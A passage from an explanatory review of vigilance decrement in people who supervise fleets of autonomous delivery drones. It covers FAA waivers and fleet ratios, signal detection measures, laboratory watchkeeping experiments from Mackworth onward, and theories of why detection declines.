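# Vigilance decrement in supervisors of autonomous aircraft fleets

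## What the supervisor of an autonomous fleet watches for

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the slowing of responses, that sets in as a person keeps watch for rare events. Psychologists have studied it since the 1940s, at first with radar and clock displays. It is now relevant to delivery companies, which put one person in charge of dozens of aircraft that plan and fly their own routes. That person's main remaining task is to notice trouble. It is unclear how far the laboratory results apply to this job, because critical events are far more frequent in almost every experiment than they would be in a reliable fleet, where a supervisor may wait days for one.

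The supervisor is the person on the ground who watches several autonomous aircraft and steps in when needed. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls this person the remote pilot in command, though the job involves less flying than that title suggests. *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), a study for the FAA by ASSURE, a consortium of universities, uses the word "supervisor" instead and lists the role's possible duties: set a mission's goal and constraints, plan it, monitor the aircraft and their surroundings, detect failures and degraded performance, and adjust. In a delivery fleet, customers set the goals and software does the planning, so the supervisor's remaining work is mostly monitoring and detecting problems.

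### A shift at the workstation

Supervisors at Wing, Alphabet's drone-delivery company, work in an office. In *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*, Blanks compares it to an air traffic control centre. A supervisor there may oversee flights in Virginia or Texas. The aircraft check their own health, flag faults and respond to many of them without help. The supervisor monitors the missions' progress, the weather, other air traffic and the general state of the system, and responds to alerts. Supervisors have no joystick, and nobody receives live video from the aircraft. If a drone is badly positioned on its charging pad, a local worker goes to move it.

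Zipline's *Introducing the future of remote operations for commercial drones* describes similar work at a rival company's control centre in North Carolina, and adds that the supervisor can override a flight path when the weather worsens or another aircraft enters the airspace unexpectedly. Both accounts are company publicity describing how the work is meant to go, and neither gives the time between alerts.

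Suppose a supervisor begins an eight-hour shift overseeing 20 delivery aircraft, all in flight. One screen shows the aircraft on a map, and another lists each one's battery, position and speed. The alert panel is empty. As orders arrive, aircraft leave, lower their packages and return without anyone touching a control. In the second hour, an alert appears for a weak radio link to aircraft 7, but the link recovers before the supervisor finishes reading the alert. The panel may then stay empty for the rest of the shift.

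Even in quiet periods, the supervisor has a lot to look at. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing, which lets the company depart from certain rules on stated conditions, requires the ground station to show eight things about each aircraft in real time: altitude, position, direction, ground speed, strength of the control link, condition of the navigation signal, battery condition and distance from the station. Twenty aircraft produce 160 changing readings, and a hundred produce 800. Nobody can read 800 numbers continuously, so the supervisor has to sample them and rely on the software to announce most of what matters.

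### Alerted and unalerted anomalies

An anomaly is a departure from normal flight that needs human judgement or action. Anomalies are alerted if the automation signals them to the supervisor and unalerted if the supervisor must notice them unaided.

The same waiver shows roughly which events belong in the alerted class. The FAA requires a sound, a visual warning or both when system performance degrades, when an aircraft leaves its geofence (the virtual boundary around its permitted area), when the control link drops, and when an intruder appears. It also requires automated emergency actions, such as returning home, descending or holding in place. By the time the supervisor of the 20 aircraft reads that aircraft 7 has lost its link, the aircraft may already be following its lost-link procedure. The supervisor still has to judge whether that procedure suits the situation.

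Software alerts the supervisor only to problems its designers wrote a rule for, so it can miss a slow drift from normal behaviour. For example, the battery of aircraft 12 might drain a little faster on each flight than the batteries of the other aircraft, while every reading stays within the permitted range. A supervisor could notice this by comparing the lines on the status list or remembering the morning's figures.

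A wrong but plausible plan is harder to spot. For example, the software might send aircraft 5 to a back garden that its map shows as empty, but where a family has since put up a marquee. The aircraft follows the plan exactly. The status list shows that its battery, link and position are normal, but not whether the plan matches what is on the ground.

Some hazards also fall outside sensor coverage, such as a new crane, a wire, or an aircraft that broadcasts nothing. Raju (2026), in the company presentation *Wing Drone Delivery*, explains that Wing's drones receive ADS-B, the radio signal aircraft use to broadcast their position. That receiver cannot detect a light aircraft without a working transmitter. Under the waiver, the FAA covers this gap by requiring visual observers to watch at least two miles of airspace around each drone in flight. According to Raju, Wing's main delivery operations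 use no visual observers and rely on an approved automated system to detect and avoid other traffic.

Time on watch can only affect the detection of things that leave some trace on the supervisor's display. On 1 March 2026, a Wing drone returning from a delivery crashed and burned in Kemah, Texas. DroneXL's *Wing* (2026), a trade-press record of the company's sites and incidents, reports that the local fire chief thought a collision with a power line possible and that the cause was under review. Even if the drone hit a power line, the crash would not be evidence of poor vigilance, because a supervisor with no camera view may have had no sign of the line.

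ASSURE's researchers wrote 38 cases of unexpected events and ten of distractions for one supervisor overseeing up to 100 delivery drones. Their scenario assumes surroundings that seldom change, predictable weather and reliable communication. Those assumptions are reasonable for a task analysis, but the one about surroundings fails in the cases of the marquee and the crane.

Even when a fault shows on the screens, it may be hard to tell which aircraft has it. Australia's regulator, CASA, warns of this in *Applying for approval to conduct one-to-many RPA operations* (2024) and adds that sometimes the only safe response is to end the flight of every drone in the group. Much of that guidance concerns light shows over closed ground. A supervisor with 20 aircraft above 20 different city streets would have much stronger reasons to identify the faulty one before ending any flights.

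### How many aircraft one person may supervise

The US rules for small civil drones stand in the eCFR's *Part 107—Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016). One of them, §107.35, bars a person from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one unmanned aircraft at the same time. A company that wants to do so needs a waiver, as Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft* notes beside the text of the rule. The FAA has granted thousands of Part 107 waivers of various kinds, and in the FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) it describes how its case-by-case conditions have grown more uniform over time, which is usually its cue to write a general rule. (That rule, the proposed Part 108 on flights beyond the pilot's sight, was still under federal review when Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108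 Rule*, reported on it on 3 December 2026.)

The FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)* explains that companies carrying other people's goods for pay also need an air carrier certificate. Wing held a waiver of §107.35 for flights over closed areas in the summer of 2025 (FAA, *Certificate of Waiver*, 2025), and a broader one followed in September. Zipline holds a much smaller permission, dated November 2025 (FAA, *Certificate of Waiver*, 2025). Neither company may use its current waiver to deliver customers' parcels for pay beyond the pilot's sight, so the available figures for paid deliveries come from the companies' own slides for a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization in May 2026 (Raju for Wing; Zipline, 2026).

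| Operator | Most aircraft per supervisor | Source and dates | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 50 | FAA waiver, 28 May to 31 August 2025 | Only where access is restricted to participants |
| Wing | 100 | FAA waiver, 2 September 2025 to 30 September 2029 | Visual observers; no paid carriage beyond line of sight |
| Zipline | 10 | FAA waiver, 19 November 2025 to 2 July 2027 | Restricted access; visual observers; no paid carriage |
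| Wing | 32, from at most 6 launch sites | Raju, 13 May 2026, for US air carrier operations | No visual observers in main operations |
| Wing | 50 | Raju, 13 May 2026, for Australia | No limit on launch sites |
| Zipline | 100 | Zipline, May 2026 | Slide names no regulator |

Australia also defaults to one aircraft per pilot, and CASA approves exceptions. Zipline's two figures, 10 and 100, probably differ because they concern different operations, since the company lists the larger one among the approvals behind its commercial service. All these numbers are limits on how many aircraft a supervisor may oversee, not counts of how many a supervisor had on screen at a given time.

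Six launch sites operating at their authorised maximum could bring Wing close to its ceiling of 32 aircraft in the air at once. DroneXL reports that each site may launch up to 400 flights a day, with departures between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. Together, the six sites would launch 2,400 flights in 15 hours, or 160 an hour, about one every 22 seconds. Raju gives a cruising speed of 104 kilometres an hour and a delivery distance of 10 kilometres, so the longest round trip takes between eleven and twelve minutes in cruise. If every flight went that far, about 31 aircraft would be in the air at once. Actual traffic may be much lighter.

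Research has not yet covered fleets this large. ASSURE's review of about 100 papers on people in charge of several uncrewed vehicles found studies of groups of two to twenty vehicles, but no field studies of the kinds of missions companies now plan.

### Event rate and signal probability

Writers on automation often conflate how much a supervisor has to inspect with how rarely the inspection finds anything.

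The event rate is the number of items per minute that the watcher must inspect, critical or not. If the supervisor of the 20 aircraft ought to look over each line of the status list once every two minutes, the event rate is ten items a minute. The signal probability, or prevalence, is the share of inspected items that are critical. Imagine that one inspection in 100,000 is the first to reveal an unalerted anomaly. The figure is invented, and the real one depends on the fleet. Then

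expected anomalies per shift = event rate × minutes on watch × signal probability.

Eight hours at ten items a minute make 4,800 inspections and 0.048 expected anomalies, or about one anomaly in 21 shifts.

Suppose the company then gives the same supervisor 20 more aircraft of the same type on similar routes. The event rate doubles to 20 items a minute, and the expected number of anomalies doubles to about one in ten shifts. The signal probability stays the same because each item is as unlikely as before to be an anomaly. It would rise if the new aircraft were of a less reliable type, or fall if a software update removed half the faults. If the display software hid every item that looked ordinary, the event rate would fall and the signal probability should rise.

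An experimenter who doubles the number of simulated aircraft but keeps four anomalies in each session doubles the event rate and halves the signal probability, and cannot tell from the result which change worsened performance.

Task load is how much work the system requires per hour, including alerts to acknowledge, calls to answer and routes to change as well as lines to inspect. It differs from how hard the work feels. Two supervisors with the same 20 aircraft and the same three alerts have the same task load, though one may find the work exhausting and the other may find it boring.

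### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

A hit is a critical event that the watcher reports, and a miss is one that goes unreported. A false alarm is a report made when nothing critical has occurred. For the supervisor, a report usually means an action, such as calling aircraft 12 back, so a false alarm can turn back a sound aircraft before it delivers its order.

The hit rate on its own is a poor measure of how well someone watches, because a supervisor who recalled every aircraft would never miss an anomaly. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, therefore uses the hit rate *H* (the share of critical events reported) together with the false-alarm rate *F* (the share of normal events reported as critical). Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the watcher tells critical events from normal ones, apart from willingness to report. The criterion, *c*,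 measures how much evidence the watcher demands before reporting:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1.

Suppose the company tests its supervisor on recorded flights, some with a draining battery like aircraft 12's. In the first half hour, the supervisor reports 84% of the bad batteries and 16% of the good ones, which gives a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0. Two hours later, the hit rate has fallen to 69%. If false alarms have also fallen, to 7%, then d′ is still about 2 and the criterion has risen to about 0.5. The supervisor can still tell good batteries from bad as well as before, but has become more reluctant to report them. If false alarms have instead risen to 31%, the criterion is still 0 but d′ has halved to about 1, so the supervisor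 has become worse at telling good batteries from bad. An instruction to report anything doubtful might correct the higher criterion, but it would not restore d′, so in the second case it would reduce misses only by adding false alarms.

Calculations like these need dozens of critical events, but real anomalies are too rare to provide that many for any one supervisor. An employer can add artificial signals, which are simulated critical events inserted into real monitoring work. For example, the status list might show a false drain on aircraft 12 for three minutes and then indicate that it was a test.

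### What the decrement is not

In this fleet, a supervisor with a vigilance decrement would notice most draining batteries promptly at the start of a watch, but later notice fewer of them or take longer to notice each one. Other problems can also cause a missed battery. Sleepiness depends on hours awake and the time of day, so it can impair a supervisor from the first minute, whereas the decrement grows with time on watch and can appear in someone fully rested. Over-trust in automation is a mistaken belief about the software, so the supervisor doesn't read the status list because the alert panel has caught everything so far. Slow takeover happens after detection, when the supervisor has noticed aircraft 12 but needs time to work out what is wrong and what to do.

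Incident records will often mix the effects of the time of day with those of the length of the watch. An environmental review by the FAA (2025) describes Zipline's proposal to fly around Dallas–Fort Worth 24 hours a day, including holidays, from as many as 75 sites with up to 400 daily flights each. If a supervisor there misses a failing battery at four in the morning, five hours into a shift, the hour and the length of the watch are both plausible causes, and an investigator can't separate them from that case alone.

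## Laboratory experiments on long watches

In a laboratory, an experimenter can start every watch at the same time of day with rested volunteers, decide in advance when each critical event will appear, and compare the first half hour with the last. Any change in detection should then come from time on watch. Norman Mackworth was the first psychologist to study watchkeeping systematically in this way, and most later experimenters kept the basic design of his test.

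### Mackworth's clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter on the alertness of tank crews, the operators missed more and more blips as a watch went on, despite extensive training and strong motivation. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to find out why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* dates the request to 1943.

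Mackworth reduced the operator's job to watching a clock. *Vigilance*, Judi See's 2014 review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes the apparatus. The face was blank, with no marks to judge distances by. Once a second, a black pointer jumped 0.3 inches around the edge. Occasionally it jumped 0.6 inches instead, and the watcher had to press a key on seeing this double jump. Each session lasted two hours.

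The double jumps came at irregular intervals, about 12 in each half hour, according to io9's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*. The event rate was 60 jumps a minute, so over two hours the watcher saw 7,200 jumps, about 48 of them double jumps. The signal probability was about one in 150, and the average wait for a double jump was two and a half minutes.

Detections fell sharply from the first half hour to the second, then more gradually over the rest of the watch. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the first drop at about 10 per cent. With 12 signals in a half hour, that is roughly one more missed signal per person, so the decline is visible only in an average over many watchers.

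Mackworth found the same decline when people listened for sounds. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field by Klein and Feltmate (2025), reports that a telephone call in mid-watch, a half-hour break or being told one's own results reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so lack of effort is a poor explanation for what happened over the Bay of Biscay.

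Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, complained that the size of the decline was "more presumed than established" and compared detection percentages from 37 studies. For signals that stayed still, such as a spot of light, the loss was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. The loss was larger when watchers had to follow something that moved or changed, as in the clock test. Teichner assumed that tired eyes caused the difference.

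Teichner had to relax his criteria for including studies because few experimenters had measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and most gave very little practice. Many also averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline. In a later analysis (1974) that See cites, he found that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes.

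If a fleet supervisor's performance declined on the same timetable, it would worsen for about the first half hour of an eight-hour shift and remain at the lower level for the other seven and a half hours. A two-hour watch is too short to show whether performance would stay at that level for the rest of a shift.

### Event rate

Each ordinary jump of the pointer is an event that the watcher has to inspect and dismiss. Jerison and Pickett (1964) found that the rate of these ordinary events affects detection, even though nobody has to respond to them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* summarises their result and several later ones: when events come faster, watchers detect fewer signals, respond more slowly and tend to show a steeper decline. In these studies, 5 events a minute is slow and 30 is fast.

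Loeb and Binford (1968) and Taub and Osborne (1968) separated the effect of pace from the effect of signal rarity by keeping the signal probability the same at a slower and a faster pace. Detection was still worse at the faster pace.

When events occur at regular intervals, such as every two seconds, a watcher can safely rest, blink or look away between them. Scerbo and colleagues (1987) presented events at irregular times, so watchers could not predict these breaks, and detection worsened.

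Unlike these volunteers, a fleet supervisor chooses when to check each piece of information. Someone who looks away for five seconds in the clock test permanently misses five events, but a supervisor who does the same can still read the battery level for aircraft 12 on the status list. If a company doubles its fleet, the supervisor may therefore check each aircraft half as often, rather than inspecting twice as fast, and find problems later. The event-rate experiments cannot measure this delay because the apparatus sets the pace.

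### Signal probability and expectation

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) varied how often signals occurred while holding the pace constant. According to Klein and Feltmate, the watcher saw a row of six discs every two seconds, and a signal was a row in which one disc was slightly larger than the others. Signals made up from 2% to 36% of the rows, or 36 to 648 an hour.

Hits and false alarms both rose with the signal probability. People who were given more signals were more willing to report one, so their criterion was lower. (Klein and Feltmate write that the criterion moved the other way, but that cannot be right if hits and false alarms both rose.) As the watch went on, hits and false alarms tended to fall and the criterion rose a little, more so when signals were rare. Averaged over all the probabilities, d′ did not change.

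Training also affects performance. In experiments in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley trained some people with frequent signals and others with rare ones. Those trained with frequent signals did better in a later test, whether its signals were frequent or rare.

The usual practice session may distort the results of these experiments. Teichner noted that experimenters generally gave people a few minutes of practice with signals at a much higher rate than in the main watch. Someone who has just seen a signal every few seconds will expect too many, report freely at first, and grow more cautious as the true rate becomes clear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. People at first made more reports than there were signals, and the ratio then fell towards one report per signal.

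Part of the laboratory decline may therefore occur because the practice session leads participants to expect too many signals. A supervisor with months of uneventful shifts no longer has that expectation. Their criterion for reporting an anomaly may already be high when the shift begins, in which case they would fail to report anomalies in the first minute as well as in the last hour.

### Signal strength, duration and place

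Stronger signals are easier to detect, and their detection also declines less over time. Corcoran and colleagues (1977) showed this within a single watch by suddenly making the sounds louder halfway through. Detection improved and stayed higher until the end.

Signal duration has a similar effect. Warm and colleagues (1970) found that people detect more signals when the signals last longer, with diminishing gains up to about four seconds. Broadbent reviewed the field in *Decision and Stress* (1971) and concluded that detections do not decline when signals remain visible.

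That conclusion applies directly to the supervisor, because a battery that drains too fast stays on the status list for the whole flight. Counting only hits could still miss the harm from a late response. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people responded more and more slowly during a watch of 40 to 50 minutes, then sped up after an interruption, and more so after a long one. A supervisor who notices the problem with aircraft 12 after 20 minutes instead of two would still score a hit, but the aircraft would have much less charge left to get home.

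Watchers also do worse when they don't know when or where a signal will come. They respond faster and more accurately to signals at regular intervals than to signals at irregular ones. When signals are more likely in some parts of a display, people look mostly at those parts. A supervisor whose only problem this month has been aircraft 7's radio link may look at aircraft 7 often and rarely check the others.

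Experiments with several displays have given contradictory results. Jerison (1963) asked people to watch three displays at once, and detection declined from the first signal. Adams and his associates used between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any moment, and found little or no decline over several hours. But their participants missed signals throughout.

A status list of 20 aircraft looks more like Adams's displays than like a single clock. If his result applies to fleet supervision, a supervisor might miss as many anomalies in the first hour as in the eighth. Shorter shifts would then do little good, no matter how steeply performance declined in the clock test.

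Practice can remove the decline for some tasks. Fisk and Schneider (1981) gave people several hundred trials, until they could find the targets quickly and almost without effort. Their detection then stayed stable throughout a watch, while tasks that still needed deliberate attention showed the usual decline. A supervisor could perhaps learn to recognize a failing battery this way, but can't practice on an anomaly that no one has anticipated.

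### Comparison with a remembered standard

For about fifteen years after the clock test, experimenters mostly counted hits, the signals that observers detected. In 1963, two teams used signal detection theory to explain why hits fall during a watch. Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion for reporting a signal rises, whereas Jane Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that moved smoothly and occasionally paused, concluded that observers' sensitivity (d′) falls.

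Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's first paper, so there was no decrement to explain. Broadbent and Gregory tried again in 1965. A light flashed every 3.5 seconds, critical flashes were slightly brighter, and people rated their confidence after every flash. Again, d′ did not fall.

Jane Mackworth and Taylor had strong evidence that detectability falls, because it fell even in their forced-choice tests. In these tests, a person has to pick which of several presentations contained the signal. Nobody can decline to answer, so reluctance to report cannot lower the score.

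One difference between the teams' experiments was pace. Jane Mackworth later ran an experiment in which the signals were brighter flashes among ordinary ones, and found that d′ fell when the ordinary flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. By 1977 Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, judged that a stricter criterion almost always explains part of the decline in hits and often explains all of it. When researchers found a significant fall in d′, it was about 20%.

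Parasuraman and Davies then sorted the published tasks by sense, number of sources, event rate and kind of comparison to find out which ones produced a fall in d′. In a simultaneous task, everything the watcher needs is on display at once, such as two lights of which one is dimmer. In a successive task, the watcher compares what is there now with a remembered standard, such as the usual brightness of a single light. d′ fell only in successive tasks with a high event rate, meaning at least one event every 2.5 seconds, and not in all of those.

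In Parasuraman (1979), each person listened for three 15-minute blocks to sounds that came either 15 or 30 times a minute. In the simultaneous task, every sound was a burst of noise, and the signal was a tone inside the burst. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder one. Signals came about once a minute at the slow pace and twice a minute at the fast pace, so about 7% of the sounds were signals at either pace. People rated their confidence after each sound.

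Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, which suggests that the response criterion rose in each. Sensitivity (d′) also fell, but only in the fast successive task.

The simultaneous task might also have protected d′ because people had to find a tone in noise, rather than because it demanded less memory. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with a pair of flashing lights. When both lights dimmed slightly, the watcher had to remember their normal brightness, and d′ fell over the watch. When only one light dimmed, or a small circle appeared inside one of them, d′ held steady, although hits fell in all three versions.

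The supervisor can look for a bad battery by comparing aircraft 12's line with its neighbours, which is a simultaneous task, or with this morning's figures from memory, which is a successive one. With 20 aircraft, the supervisor sees ten events a minute, well below Parasuraman and Davies's threshold of 24, which the same routine would reach with 48 aircraft.

### The meta-analysis by See and colleagues

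See and colleagues (1995) conducted a meta-analysis of 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, which included 138 experimental conditions. To put the results on a common scale, they calculated an effect size for each condition. They subtracted sensitivity in the last period of the watch from sensitivity in the first, then divided the difference by a measure of the random variation in the scores. A positive effect size means that sensitivity fell.

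They also added a distinction that Parasuraman and Davies had not used. In a sensory task, the watcher judges a physical property such as loudness or brightness. In a cognitive task, the watcher judges symbols, for example by looking for a zero among blurred digits. Klein and Feltmate reproduce the averages:

| Comparison | Event rate | Material | Conditions | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
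| Simultaneous | Low | Sensory | 7 | 0.91 |
| Simultaneous | Low | Symbols | 1 | 0.00 |
| Simultaneous | High | Sensory | 30 | 0.74 |
| Simultaneous | High | Symbols | 30 | 0.47 |
| Successive | Low | Sensory | 15 | 0.38 |
| Successive | Low | Symbols | 3 | 0.78 |
| Successive | High | Sensory | 45 | 0.72 |
| Successive | High | Symbols | 5 | 0.76 |

Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71. See and colleagues concluded that the loss is far more widespread than Parasuraman and Davies had thought. The largest average effect was in simultaneous sensory tasks at a low event rate, which should show no loss under Parasuraman and Davies's rule, but that average comes from only seven conditions.

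When See and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the conditions, the predicted loss was almost nothing at the slowest event rates in successive sensory tasks and in simultaneous tasks with symbols. At the fastest rates, it rose to 1.0 in the former and 0.5 in the latter. In the other two combinations, it shrank modestly as events came faster. So a fall in hits is most likely to come from the criterion alone in slow versions of the first two kinds of task.

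Because a status list consists of symbols and the supervisor reads it slowly, the model predicts little loss of sensitivity when the supervisor compares neighbouring lines. For comparing a figure with a remembered one, the averages are 0.78 and 0.76, among the highest in the table. The evidence for both statements is thin, since only one condition covers slow comparisons between neighbouring symbols and only eight cover remembered symbols at any speed.

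### The same lost hits from different causes

Suppose an experimenter presents 50 signals and 1,000 normal events in each half hour. In the first half hour a watcher detects 45 of the signals and makes 50 false alarms. In the last, the watcher detects only 40. The missing five hits could come about in several ways:

| Period and cause | Hits (of 50) | False alarms (of 1,000) | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
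| First half hour | 45 | 50 | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| Last half hour, criterion has risen | 40 | 19 | 2.9 | 0.6 |
| Last half hour, sensitivity has fallen | 40 | 114 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Last half hour, watcher absent one minute in nine | 40 | 44 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The first two causes can be told apart only by the false alarms, which fall to 19 if the criterion has risen and more than double if sensitivity has fallen.

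In the last row, the watcher stops attending for one minute in nine but performs as before the rest of the time. Hits and false alarms both drop by a ninth. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher criterion, although neither changed while the watcher was attending. Jerison and Pickett warned in 1963 that the decrement might result from the decision whether to attend at all.

These causes differ in how much they impair a supervisor's work. In the clock test, a person who daydreams for a minute will miss a double jump that happens in that minute. If a battery drains for half an hour, the same lapse delays a supervisor's response by at most a minute. A lasting loss of sensitivity could keep the supervisor from noticing the battery for the whole flight.

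### False alarms close to zero

Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that much of the reported loss of sensitivity is an artifact of how sensitivity is calculated. In many modern tests, people make hardly any false alarms. When their criterion rises, meaning they become less willing to report a signal, hits fall but false alarms are already too rare to fall much further. Calculated sensitivity therefore drops even if their ability to detect signals has not changed.

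In a short test, measured sensitivity (d′) can fall even when the watcher's real sensitivity has not changed. For example, if each half of the test has 200 normal events, a careful watcher with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% will probably make no false alarms in the first half. Because z of zero is minus infinity, the experimenter has to enter a small number instead, such as half a false alarm. With 90% hits, d′ is then 4.1. In the second half the watcher is more cautious, so hits fall to 80% and the true false-alarm rate falls to about 0.02%. The false-alarm count is still zero and the experimenter again enters half a false alarm, so d′ falls to 3.6.

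Thomson and colleagues tried to show this in an experiment. People watched a series of words and responded whenever a word named a four-legged creature (a target). For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. For the other group, a few of those words were replaced with lures, which named creatures without four legs and appeared as often as targets. Lures increase false alarms, so the false alarm rate had room to fall.

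When the researchers counted responses to all the words, both groups seemed to lose sensitivity and become more cautious. When they counted only targets and lures, both groups still became more cautious but showed no loss of sensitivity.

Fraulini and colleagues published a reply to Thomson and colleagues, objecting to their theory and methods. Klein and Feltmate agree with the reply that Thomson and colleagues left out large parts of the literature. Thomson and colleagues' criticism applies best to short, easy tests, which are common. For example, Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test*, a software version of the clock, has a 20-minute form. The criticism applies poorly to Jane Mackworth and Taylor's work, because most of their conditions produced many false alarms and forced choice removes the response criterion from the score.

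The choice of formula also affects the results. Many researchers replace d′ with A′, a related measure that doesn't assume bell curves. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ fell whenever the watcher became more cautious or more liberal, even though true sensitivity never changed. Another measure, Az, calculated after adding half a response to every count, performed well even when false alarms were near zero.

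McCarley and Yamani (2021) varied the strength of the signal and plotted how often people reported it at each strength. This gives a rising line called a psychometric curve, which they compared between early and late in the watch. If watchers lose sensitivity, the curve becomes flatter because weak and strong signals are harder to tell apart. If they become more cautious about reporting signals, the curve keeps its shape but shifts towards stronger signals. If their attention sometimes lapses, they miss even unmistakable signals, so the top of the curve stays below 100%.

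McCarley and Yamani found strong evidence that people became less sensitive and more cautious, and that they lapsed more often. This result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of low false alarm rates, because the shape of the whole psychometric curve supports it.

Another group soon applied the method to a much larger set of data and got a different answer. The data came from a test of attention by Luna and colleagues, in which people report the direction of an arrow but press a different key when the arrow is slightly too high or too low, as it is in about a quarter of the trials. Sensitivity, as measured by A′, had clearly declined in these data. Feltmate and colleagues had seen a similar decline in their own version of the test, from about 0.905 to 0.886. When the group analyzed the larger set with psychometric curves, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

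Researchers agree that hits fall during a long watch. Klein and Feltmate conclude that lapses and scarce false alarms can each make sensitivity appear to fall as well, but that it would be wrong to rule out a real loss in every kind of task. They want researchers to repeat the older comparisons between kinds of task with methods that avoid these artefacts. Until someone does, the averages in the 1995 meta-analysis are probably too high by an unknown amount, which may differ between kinds of task.

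### Laboratory watches and fleet watches

Supervising a fleet should be easier than the laboratory task in some ways, notably because the pace is slower, signals last longer and there are alerts, but harder because anomalies are rarer and more varied. Driving a partly automated car is more like supervising a fleet than the clock test is. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) cites an analysis of one such car whose drivers had to interact with it only once every 150 to 250 miles, or every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

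The fleet column below assumes that the supervisor of 20 aircraft looks at each line every two minutes, and that one in 100,000 inspections involves an anomaly that triggered no alert. The anomaly rate is invented.

| Condition | Laboratory | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Length of watch | 45 minutes (Parasuraman) to two hours (Mackworth) | Eight hours |
| Event rate | 60 a minute (Mackworth); 15 or 30 (Parasuraman); the apparatus sets the pace | About 10 a minute; the supervisor sets the pace |
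| Signal probability | 0.67% (Mackworth); about 7% (Parasuraman); 2% to 36% (Baddeley and Colquhoun) | 0.001% |
| Average wait for a critical event | Two and a half minutes (Mackworth); 30 or 60 seconds (Parasuraman) | About 21 shifts |
| Duration of the signal | Usually a moment | Minutes or longer for a draining battery |
| Place of the signal | One known spot in the clock test; up to 36 sources in Adams's experiments | Any of 160 readings, or nowhere on the display |
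| Standard of comparison | The event beside it, or a remembered tone or brightness | The neighbouring aircraft, or this morning's figures |
| Kind of signal | One kind, which the experimenter describes beforehand | Many kinds, some of which nobody has foreseen |
| Help from automation | None | Alerts for the faults that designers wrote rules for |
| Experience beforehand | A few minutes of practice with frequent signals | Months of work with almost no signals |
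| Result of a false alarm | A wrong key press | A sound aircraft turns back with its parcel |

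## Theories of why detection declines

Signal detection theory can show whether a supervisor has become more reluctant to report a failing battery or worse at recognising one, but it can't explain why. The cause matters to a company designing the supervisor's job, because more work should help if detection declines from boredom but make things worse if it declines because watching is exhausting.

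Norman Mackworth based his explanation on experiments in which animals gradually stop responding once the rewards end. Psychologists have since proposed many others. Most current debate concerns five: falling arousal, exhausted attention, mindless routine, wandering thoughts, and the lost chance to do something better.

### Falling arousal

According to arousal theory, a quiet, repetitive watch stimulates the brain too little to maintain arousal, the body's general level of wakefulness and readiness to react. As arousal falls, the watcher misses signals they would have noticed at the start.

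*The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) traces the change to the locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that supplies almost all of the cortex's noradrenaline. When these cells fire at a moderate baseline rate, they respond to relevant events with distinct bursts. When the baseline is too low or too high, the brain's responses to relevant and irrelevant events become harder to tell apart, and the person is easily distracted.

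Researchers distinguish passive fatigue, which comes from having too little to do, from active fatigue, which comes from sustained mental work. A supervisor risks passive fatigue after looking at an empty alert panel for three hours, and active fatigue after steering 20 aircraft around a storm for the same length of time.

Some of the evidence that low arousal causes the decline comes from stimulants. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine reduces the decline. Klein and Feltmate write that nicotine, amphetamine or caffeine reversed it in two-year-old rats, and that caffeine reduced it in jumping spiders. But a stimulant could improve performance even if low arousal did not cause the decline.

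Chong and Baldwin describe an experiment by Körber and colleagues that is closer to fleet work. People monitored a simulated car that controlled its own speed and steering. Their pupils shrank steadily, a sign of falling arousal. They reported more mind-wandering at the end and tended to respond more slowly to unusual sounds.

Other bodily measures fit the account poorly. Heart rate and skin conductance, two standard signs of arousal, do not reliably change with detection performance (Davies and Parasuraman, 1982). The account also implies that noise should keep people alert, but *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance* (Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman, 2009) describes an experiment in which the sound of a passing jet lowered watchers' sensitivity and made the work feel harder.

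If falling arousal is the main cause, a supervisor's performance should depend on how much is happening, whether or not any of it matters. An hour with three harmless radio-link alerts would be safer than an hour with none.

### Depletion of attentional resources

*Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews, 2008) argues that watching is mentally demanding. In this theory, the watcher has to decide without pause whether each event is a signal. This uses up attentional resources faster than the brain can replenish them, so fewer remain for later events.

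Part of their case rests on workload ratings. After a watch, people fill in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration, and typically report substantial workload and considerable stress. These ratings show that the work feels hard, but not that a mental resource has run out. A person may find it hard to keep watching because the display is dull.

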